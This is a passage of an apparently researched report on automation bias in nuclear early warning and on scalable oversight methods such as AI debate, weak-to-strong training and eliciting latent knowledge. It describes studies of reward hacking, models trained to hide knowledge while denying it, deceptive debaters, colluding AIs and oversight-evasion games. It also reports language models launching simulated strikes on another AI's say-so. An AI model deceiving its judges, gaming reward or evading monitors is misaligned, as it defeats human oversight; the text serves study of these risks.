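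In the survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not enough to see its limits. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. Warning crews are practised and confident in their own work, which suggests they would defer less than the public. This would protect them against a poor machine, but trusting their own skill would not help them if they could not see the evidence.

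Evidence on the effect of time pressure alone is thin, given its importance. *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), lists limited time, workload and task complexity among the conditions that affect how often people over-rely on a machine, because all three use up attention. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who reported that over-reliance is particularly strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when a screen makes acceptance the default. A nuclear alarm could meet all of these conditions at once.

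Time pressure probably increases automation bias mainly by keeping people from checking the advice. It may have much less effect on an officer who could not check the warning even with more time, but studies in which every participant could have checked the advice do not show whether this is so.

### A simulated crisis with North Korea

An undergraduate thesis studied a situation closer to nuclear warning, giving 113 people five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk rating, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. The researcher had actually set the ratings, using only the 25 indicators that participants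 could read for themselves.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI was reliable in all four. The other group saw it make one serious error, giving a low-risk crisis a rating that was obviously too high. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

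Of the participants who had seen only good performance from the AI, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen it fail. These percentages would fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, with about 11, 3 and 4 launches respectively. The difference is large but based on few launches, and 68 percent of the participants reported no significant expertise.

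Unlike in the aircraft test, the AI here had no private information. Participants could read all of its inputs but could not follow its reasoning. A real system might draw on thousands of reports that no officer has seen, which would make it harder to disagree with.

Whether the launches show a bias depends on what participants should have believed. The adviser had been right four times out of four, so they might reasonably have thought it read the indicators better than they did, and raising their estimates after its warning was not foolish. The launches are harder to justify. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61 percent. By the earlier formula for comparing the two mistakes, this makes sense only if a mistaken strike is about one and a half times as bad as failing to act against a real attack. A pre-emptive strike might prevent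 an attack, which launching after a warning cannot, but few people would consider starting a nuclear war by mistake only that much worse.

The researcher recommends training in which operators see the AI fail, since one failure was enough to remove the effect. This makes sense for a system that is often wrong. But the AI's advice in the deciding scenario never fit the evidence, so doubt was the right response, and the comparison cannot show whether people who had seen a failure would also have dismissed a correct alarm. The AI also failed badly in one of four crises, which is a terrible record, and an officer would be mistaken to carry the resulting distrust over to a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A fairer exercise would show failures about as often as the real system produced them, or at least tell trainees how rare they were.

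The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so a trusted expert might have swayed participants just as much. This is plausible because people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey switched answers most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst. Participants in the experiment also knew that nobody would die. Real leaders might take more care, or stress might make them think less clearly, and the researcher gives reasons to expect either.

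The same researcher ran the crises on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each in every condition. Without the AI rating, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a rating from the apparently reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 percent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a second AI that reads the first one's rating may still repeat it instead of checking it. The researcher would keep separate systems from seeing each other's output.

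### What people add to a better machine

Officers could weigh the machine's assessment with their own instead of simply following or rejecting it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores.

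On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how governments describe human control of nuclear decisions.

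Cabrera and colleagues ran a set of experiments with the same screen and the same kind of participants for each task. An AI identified fake hotel reviews correctly 73 percent of the time, and people managed 55 percent. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69 percent, much better than people alone but still worse than the AI alone. For classifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent and people scored 81 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, and that people who are worse than the machine do not know which of its answers to reject.

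If that is right, letting officers overrule a superhuman system whenever they disagree would probably make warnings less accurate. But these experiments score average performance, and a veto that causes extra missed detections may still be worth having if it prevents a mistaken launch. Vaccaro and her colleagues were measuring something else, and their results varied so much between studies that the average is a weak guide to any one kind of work.

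In these experiments, neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer significantly changed the combined performance of people and AI, though designers often propose both and the Defense Innovation Unit wants them from vendors. The kind of participant made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and her colleagues think there may be more to gain from giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does better, but only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, and their small average gain could have been chance.

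Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic because of how researchers ran the experiments. They found that a typical study in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis gave people one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its answers and people received feedback, the combination tended to do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback it did worse by 0.31.

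The contrast is suggestive, but it compares different studies. No study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments might explain the gain. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. Berger and his colleagues say that only experiments that vary the feedback could settle whether it caused the gain.

If their argument applies to warning crews, explanations help only when crews can learn from feedback which ones to believe. Crews get that feedback on launches, but little or none on nuclear payloads or an enemy's intentions. An AI's explanation for classifying an attack as deliberate would then be the kind that accompanied losses in these studies. Having two AI systems debate each other before a judge is another approach to this problem.

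In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated the precision of their own judgment than because they doubted the AI. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An officer with both habits would check a confident alarm less carefully and still rely too much on her own judgment.

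They recommend letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and having people, shown its prediction, decide the rest. That suits fact-checking, where mistakes are numerous but each does little harm. In nuclear warning, it would leave the AI to decide what to make of its own high-confidence report of a massive attack, the case in which a mistake would do the most harm. Professional training does not remove the problem of combining human and AI judgments, either. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average.

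### Reliable machines and answers that are hard to check

Researchers on aviation and industrial control used to think that automation bias arose mainly when people had to do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and also found it among people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis, when checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. They call this mental demand "verification complexity". By their account, an alarm that officers could check only with great effort would be especially likely to mislead them. An alarm they could not check at all is a more extreme case than any the concept covers.

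According to Kahn and colleagues, the same review reported that people made more of these errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People seem to stop checking after a long run of good results. A more accurate machine can still lead to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose one system is wrong once in 100 cases and its operators catch half of the errors, while another is wrong once in 1,000 and its operators catch none. The operators of the second system are more biased, but they end up with one-fifth as many mistakes. The danger is that nobody will be checking when a rare mistake occurs.

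Lyell and Coiera note that the studies they reviewed reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few made a statistical comparison with a group that had no machine. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, add that earlier reviews covered traditional computer aids and that research on modern AI remains limited. This difference could matter because people may be warier of a simple alert than of a system that answers in fluent prose.

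*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which people prescribed drugs with the help of ordinary computer software. When the software failed to flag errors, participants missed between a quarter and a third more of them, depending on the condition, and when it gave false alerts, they acted on 52 to 66 percent of them. Correct software greatly reduced prescribing errors. Making the task more complex or interrupting participants had no effect, which does not fit well with the idea that mental load causes the bias.

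In a related experiment on prescribing, participants also opened the relevant drug references less often when the software gave them wrong advice than when they had no software, and the less time they spent looking, the more errors they made. The researchers note that attempts to help people verify advice have had little success. According to Kahn and colleagues, however, Romeo and Conti's review found that the most effective designs push people to verify the machine's output independently. Even if such designs work, they cannot help an officer who has no independent way to check the assessment.

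*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, which is following a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, which is following it despite being aware of such evidence. The people who did not open the drug references showed the weak form. The people who launched on North Korea may have shown the strong form, since mild indicators were on their screens. An officer with no evidence except the alarm fits neither definition. If she follows a false alarm, she may have been unlucky rather than biased, so a low rate of automation bias in a laboratory does not mean that she will be safe from false alarms she cannot detect.

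Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. It also cites a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. Perhaps experience teaches people to judge an answer but also to relax when a familiar system raises no alerts. The pilots' mistake is a serious worry for warning crews, who spend thousands of hours watching for something that has never happened. If the software discards a real track, experience may make the crew less likely to notice.

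Experiments on doctors suggest that machine advice also changes how sure people feel. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and it rose without justification in about a third of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong. An officer's confidence in an alarm may likewise come from the machine, and if so, it is not additional evidence of an attack.

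### Blame as a reason to defer

The experiments described so far barely test the fear of blame, which Amoroso and his colleagues see as a reason for operators to defer. Participants did not risk their jobs by misidentifying an aircraft, and those in the North Korean crisis scenarios did not have to justify their decisions to anyone.

Evidence on accountability in general is more encouraging, but it doesn't apply to advice that users cannot check. Goddard and her colleagues list emphasising a user's accountability among the things that reduce automation bias, which suggests that people examine a decision more closely when they expect to answer for it. Accountability presumably helps because those people have information they can use to check the advice.

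*Check the box!* reports a hiring experiment that measured how closely people examined the data behind a computer system's output. Participants selected job candidates with the system's help, and the researchers recorded how long they spent on each successive layer of data. In one task, 32 people told they were responsible for the decision spent an average of 55 seconds in a layer of detailed data, compared with 48 seconds for 28 people in a control group. A third group of 33, told that the system could make errors, spent 74 seconds there. Times varied widely, with a spread of more than 60 seconds in every group, so the seven-second difference could easily be due to chance, and even the larger difference for the group warned about errors is uncertain.

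The experiment tested the effect of being responsible for the outcome, whichever way the participant decided. The officer, however, expects more blame for a mistake made against the machine's advice than for the same mistake made following it. To test the effect of that difference, researchers would have to threaten people with a larger penalty for mistakes made against the advice and see whether they deferred more, preferably in a task where they could not find out whether the advice was right.

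Legal and moral standards may add to the imbalance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* associates the weak form of bias with negligence, because the person ignored easily available evidence. An officer who had no such evidence could hardly be negligent in that way, so following the machine would be the safe choice for her career regardless of how reliable the alarm was.

Fear of blame can also push toward restraint. Kahn and her colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are the same. For an officer, the effect depends on which choice counts as acting. If an alarm goes up the chain of command unless she stops it, letting it through will feel safer. If it goes up only when she confirms it, the same fear will make her hesitate to confirm. The people who write the procedures can therefore choose whether an anxious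 officer is more likely to pass on a false alarm or hold back a real one.

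## Tests of methods for supervising an AI stronger than its judge

An officer who cannot check an alarm alone might be able to check it with the help of other machines. AI researchers study a general form of this problem, called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system that does a task better than they do. They are mainly concerned with training, in which developers reward an AI system for good answers and will sometimes reward a convincing bad one if they cannot tell the difference. A warning centre could use scalable oversight methods in peacetime to train a system on cases its officers cannot judge unaided, or use them to test a live alarm.

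Trials of these methods have so far used short stories, mathematics problems and games, not warning data. Four conditions of a nuclear crisis affect how far their results carry over. Officers have only minutes to decide. Much of the evidence is secret, so the person judging an alarm may not be allowed to see it. There is no ground truth about nuclear attacks to train on. An adversary may be jamming sensors, faking signals or hiding launches.

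### Two machines argue before a weaker judge

The best-studied method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which its inventors say only experiments can settle. If the claim is true, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest, because a lie would give its opponent a winning point.

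Debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to check herself. For example, suppose she wants to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, but can test only one number. Alice, one of the debaters, states a total and says how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests it.

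Irving and his colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If it only has to check a solution that someone else has found, it can handle the class NP, which includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a debate over a question q, Alice can win if:

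∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her case. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

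"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that two AIs argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. The paper calls its theoretical argument for the method an analogy, because it assumes that the debaters argue perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges the final step. Debate also has to end in something the judge can see for herself, so it can't settle whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. In a small experiment, two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and showed an AI judge one pixel of it at a time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the judge sided with the right answer 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent accuracy on six random pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not alter any, so the experiment did not test what happens when the evidence itself is false, as when an adversary fakes a rocket plume.

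### When neither side can find the flaw

The 2018 result assumed that an honest debater could do an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who can use exponentially many. But these protocols require the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form people could check, and an argument based on thousands of sensor readings would be very long.

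Debaters can avoid that length by breaking an argument into parts and examining only the disputed ones. But this creates the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build an argument so long and complicated that an honest debater had no simple rebuttal.

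The usual example is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but factoring it is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to challenge one, almost certainly picks a true one, and so loses.

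*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest side of a debate has to do. A prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover breaks that sub-claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a piece is small enough for a person to understand and judge. In each round, the prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly pointed out.

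Suppose the prover makes ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. After another round like this, it is off by only 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it cannot locate.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover that uses comparable computing effort. An honest prover can always win, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when no sub-claim's probability of being wrong exceeds ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number. An alarm that depends on both a satellite report and a radar report being true has a ρ of 2, while one that depends on 20 separate inferences all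 being true has a ρ of 20. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, each with the same ρ, the guaranteed reward would be 1/16 for the two-report alarm and 1/160,000 for the other.

The protocol rejects a claim, even a true one, if the prover has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. In a warning centre, whether rejection is safe depends on the claim. Rejecting "an attack is under way" might mean ignoring real missiles, and rejecting "this is a false alarm" might help start a war. Officers would therefore have to treat a rejected claim as unproved rather than false.

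Theory in this field is still changing. The published version of the prover-estimator proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the way the preprint defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another protocol. This work does not establish how well people judge real arguments.

### What human judges achieved

Early trials of debates lasting only one or two turns found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first such gain on a realistic task. The researchers recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge, who had not read the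 story, decided when to stop the debate. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters. A program generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one most likely to persuade. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text. It asked people about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, with participants chosen so that about half began with a false general belief. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and no software verified their evidence.

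| Questions and debaters | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 Turbo selected for persuasiveness | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Obscure technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate worked well when the judge lacked facts that the debaters could prove. The 2026 gain, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, is statistically significant, but judges still did little better than a coin toss. The published percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and with groups that small, chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between them afterwards. Khan and his colleagues warned that their result holds only when debaters can show verified evidence. Without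 it, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a rival story that the judge could not disprove. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier work with AI judges, debate improved on a single adviser less in mathematics, coding and logic than on questions about a hidden story.

Khan and his colleagues found that optimising a single adviser to persuade made AI judges less accurate, while optimising debaters to persuade made them more accurate. In the 2023 trial, human advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. An officer questioning one warning system is in the position of a judge with a single adviser. The trials exaggerate the risk to her, though, because their advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a superhuman system would rarely be wrong.

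The judges' high confidence was not reliable enough for a nuclear decision. In the 2023 debates, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right 88 percent of the time. In the 2026 trial, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75 percent of the time. An equally overconfident officer could report near-certainty of an attack when the probability was 75 percent.

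A judge's prior beliefs also matter, since warning officers have seen only false nuclear alarms. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 judge claims about it. With debate they reached 70.1 percent accuracy, and AI judges imitating similar people reached 78.5 percent. These results are encouraging for officers who expect an alarm to be false, but the debaters could draw on a large public record about Covid-19.

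In the trial by Carro and colleagues, combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, while discussion after the debate brought no improvement. A warning centre could easily collect its officers' separate verdicts before they joined a conference call, if several of them had time to read the debate.

### Machines as judges and as trainees

An AI judge could read a debate in seconds, but the same trial gives little reason to rely on one. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and appeared to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though chance could explain the fall. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict, whether or not it was right. Discussion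 did help a panel of seven judges drawn from different models, which suggests that a government using AI judges should draw them from more than one system.

Irving and his colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method, so a system that has learned to give honest answers no longer needs to debate. A warning centre could therefore hold its debates in peacetime, when officers have hours to judge them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions and another copy criticised them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right, and its verdicts were the main source of reward.

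Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, against 72.6 percent without it. Training on the real answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate with the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without it and training on the real answers.

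The training never used the correct answers, which seems to suit a field without ground truth, but the researchers knew the judge was being fooled because they used those answers to measure accuracy. Nobody could measure accuracy this way for judgments about nuclear payloads or an enemy's intentions. In early runs, the critic also wrote longer and longer criticisms until the judge rejected almost every solution, right or wrong. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but also kept the critic from making subtle points. In a warning centre, a critic like the one in the early runs could persuade officers to dismiss real alarms. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome.

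### One alarm, judged by debate

Suppose an AI warning system reports four missiles rising from the North Pacific, and officers have eight minutes. Two other AI systems read its data. One argues that the attack is real, and the other argues that the alarm is false. Some writers have proposed permanently assigning an AI to argue that alarms are false.

The system defending the alarm argues that four plumes appeared within 20 seconds and match a known type of missile. Its opponent replies that one satellite saw all four while facing the rising sun, and that a second satellite with an overlapping view reported nothing. The defender answers that the second satellite was switched off for maintenance. An officer can check this by calling that satellite's control station. Because the answer comes from outside the warning system, it lets her independently check an assessment that had seemed impossible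 to check. She might never have found the question among thousands of readings without the debate.

The debate goes less well if the alarm rests on a faint pattern across 3,000 readings. The opponent says that noise can produce the same pattern but cannot name a faulty reading, so the defender probably wins under the original rules. Under the prover-estimator rules, the opponent would give the defender's sub-claims low probabilities, and the defender would lose unless it could show which of those probabilities were wrong. If it lost, the officer would learn that the alarm was unproved, but a real attack with a faint signal might give the same result.

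If the missiles are real and the debate is about whether they carry nuclear warheads, neither debater can show the officer judging it any evidence that settles the question.

Even in the favourable case, reading time is a constraint. The AI systems could write their arguments in seconds, but an officer needs about four minutes to read 900 words, which is half the time she has. A shorter debate would be risky, because debate brought no gain in the one- and two-turn trials, and a quarter of the mistakes in the 2023 debates involved judges who had stopped after one round.

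Secrecy is another difficulty, because the defender's best evidence might be an intercepted message that the officer has no clearance to read. If the defender did not quote it, the officer would have only the defender's word, and Khan and his colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotes. Quoting the message could reveal the secret to everyone who later read the transcript. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who argue honestly can still disclose information they should not.

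An adversary could defeat the verification. In the trials, a genuine quotation from a story was always true of the story. In a warning centre, verification would show that a reading came from the satellite, but not that the satellite had detected a missile. If an enemy had faked the plumes, both debaters could quote the readings accurately and the officer would still not know the plumes were fake.

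By the earlier arithmetic, the alarm raises a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack to 50 percent. Suppose the officer is right 88 percent of the time after a debate, the best human result in the trials, and her errors are independent of the machine's. Her verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7, and moves the chance of attack to 88 percent if she judges the alarm real or 12 percent if she judges it false. Both figures are too low for a launch that requires 99 percent certainty and high enough to move the president to shelter at a threshold of 1 percent. The same was true at 50 percent, so in this case the debate changes neither decision.

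The judge's verdict matters more when the alarm alone has just crossed the launch threshold. With a prior of 1 in 10, the alarm gives odds of 111 to 1 that the attack is real, which is enough to launch. A verdict of "false alarm" lowers the odds to about 15 to 1, which is not enough. But if the officers treated that verdict as a veto, they would also stop about 12 percent of justified responses to real attacks. The debaters use the same data as the warning system, so the judge's errors would not be fully independent of the system's, and her verdict would be worth less unless the debate led her to outside evidence. That evidence, as with the call about the satellite, could be worth far more than her impression of who argued better.

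### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another method, weak-to-strong training, makes the weaker party the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. The strong model did much better than its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap in performance between the two. Both models are now far behind the best, and much recent work tries to explain when the effect occurs.

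A strong model may outperform its weaker teacher because it has already learned most of what it needs from general training and uses the teacher's labels only to learn which of its abilities to apply. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this in a simplified mathematical model. Prior training must bring the strong model close enough to the right solution. It then improves at first and levels off at a limit set by the teacher's bias. More labels do not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, also using a simplified model, finds one regime in which the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range, and another in which a large enough student keeps benefiting from more.

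A warning centre could train a strong model on its officers' past judgments. The model might learn to avoid mistakes that follow no pattern, such as a tired officer occasionally misreading a launch, but it would probably learn any consistent mistake, such as always misreading one kind of launch. Every nuclear alarm so far has been false, so a model could agree with all the officers' final verdicts by never confirming an attack.

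Simulated attacks would make up for the lack of real ones in the record, but the model's weak teachers would then be the people who designed the simulations, and it would learn their blind spots. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes training a separate network to predict which of the teacher's labels are reliable, then training the student model only on those. That network needs a small set of cases with correct answers, which warning centres have for launches and trajectories but not for nuclear attacks.

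Secrecy and short decision times are less of an obstacle to weak-to-strong training, because a government could do it in classified facilities over months. The training could produce a more accurate warning system, but it would not give officers a way to check an alarm.

### A system that may know its sensors were fooled

Suppose again that an enemy has faked four missile plumes. A system that combines many sources might pick up signs of the fake, perhaps because the plumes fade at slightly the wrong rate. It could even use them to predict, correctly, that the radars will detect no missiles. It might still report an attack, because its developers trained it to report what the satellites show.

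Christiano and other researchers set out this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes it as recovering what a model knows internally when people cannot trust its outputs to reveal it. Ordinary training can cause the problem even if the system isn't hostile, because people can reward a report only by comparing it with what they believe happened.

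A system could learn to report what it has inferred about the world, or to report what an officer looking at the screens would conclude. The two reports agree whenever the sensors are right, so both earn the same reward. They differ only when the sensors mislead the officers, and then the officers who label the training cases give the wrong label too. Training therefore cannot favour honest reporting, and may penalise it.

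Few systems fit this description as closely as a nuclear warning system. Officers see a distant launch only through sensors, and an enemy has good reason to deceive those sensors. An intruder in the network might produce false missiles or hide real ones behind a normal-looking screen. Some deceptions do come to light, which gives warning centres an advantage over the general problem. Engineers could replay the 1979 training tape, or stage new fakes without telling the people who label the data, and reward the system for reporting them. That would teach it to expose known tricks, but it might not make it expose a new one.

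Researchers have tested ways to draw out hidden knowledge, mostly on systems where they had planted it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closest to the warning problem because it separates sensor readings from the truth. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computations.

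A larger study followed in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025). They trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques helped an AI auditor guess the fact better than simple baselines did. The best was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model finish the sentence.

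These results are promising for an officer with little time, because a system can finish a sentence in seconds. But the researchers could tell when a technique had worked because they had chosen the secrets, and an officer would have no such way to check. If she began the answer with "the sensor data are fake because", a fluent system might supply a plausible reason whether or not it had detected anything. *Towards Robust Model Organisms* adds that researchers had tested such techniques on models not built to resist them.

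Eliciting latent knowledge is the only one of these methods aimed directly at an adversary who manipulates the inputs. However, even a perfect technique could reveal a deception only if the system had noticed it, so it would not help if the fake plumes fooled the system as well as the officers.

### How large a gap oversight can bridge

All these methods become harder to use as the gap between judge and machine grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harder. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from defeating its oversight. In the debate game, the Guard judges two debaters. In the code game, it looks for a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Wargames, which is not about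 nuclear war, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures general ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. For each oversight game, the paper fits a curve relating general ability to skill as Guard (the overseer) or Houdini (the system being overseen). It then estimates how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 points stronger than its overseer.

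| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is far higher than the other methods', but it is close to the 50% that judges would get by guessing between two answers, so it amounts to almost no oversight. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges of debates on most of the question sets, while stronger debaters were hardly more successful at misleading judges. In the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the defenders. The effect of a gap in ability between an AI and its judge depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for missile warning.

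The numbers are probably too pessimistic for a warning system that is honest but sometimes mistaken, because the Houdinis were trying to win. They would be more relevant if an enemy had corrupted the system or if its training had taught it to mislead officers. Engels and colleagues also caution that they prompted the models to play deceptive roles rather than training them to deceive, that they took their measure of general ability from a public ranking of chatbots, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive a judge.

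Their estimates already account for a remedy called nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. In some games a chain works better than having the weakest system check the strongest directly, but every link has to succeed. Five links that each succeed 90 percent of the time would all succeed only 59 percent of the time. A government could build such a chain in peacetime, with each generation of warning software testing its successor on classified data. The officers would judge only the oldest system, and they could vouch for it only on events whose outcome they had learned.

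## Incidents in which operators followed or overrode machine warnings

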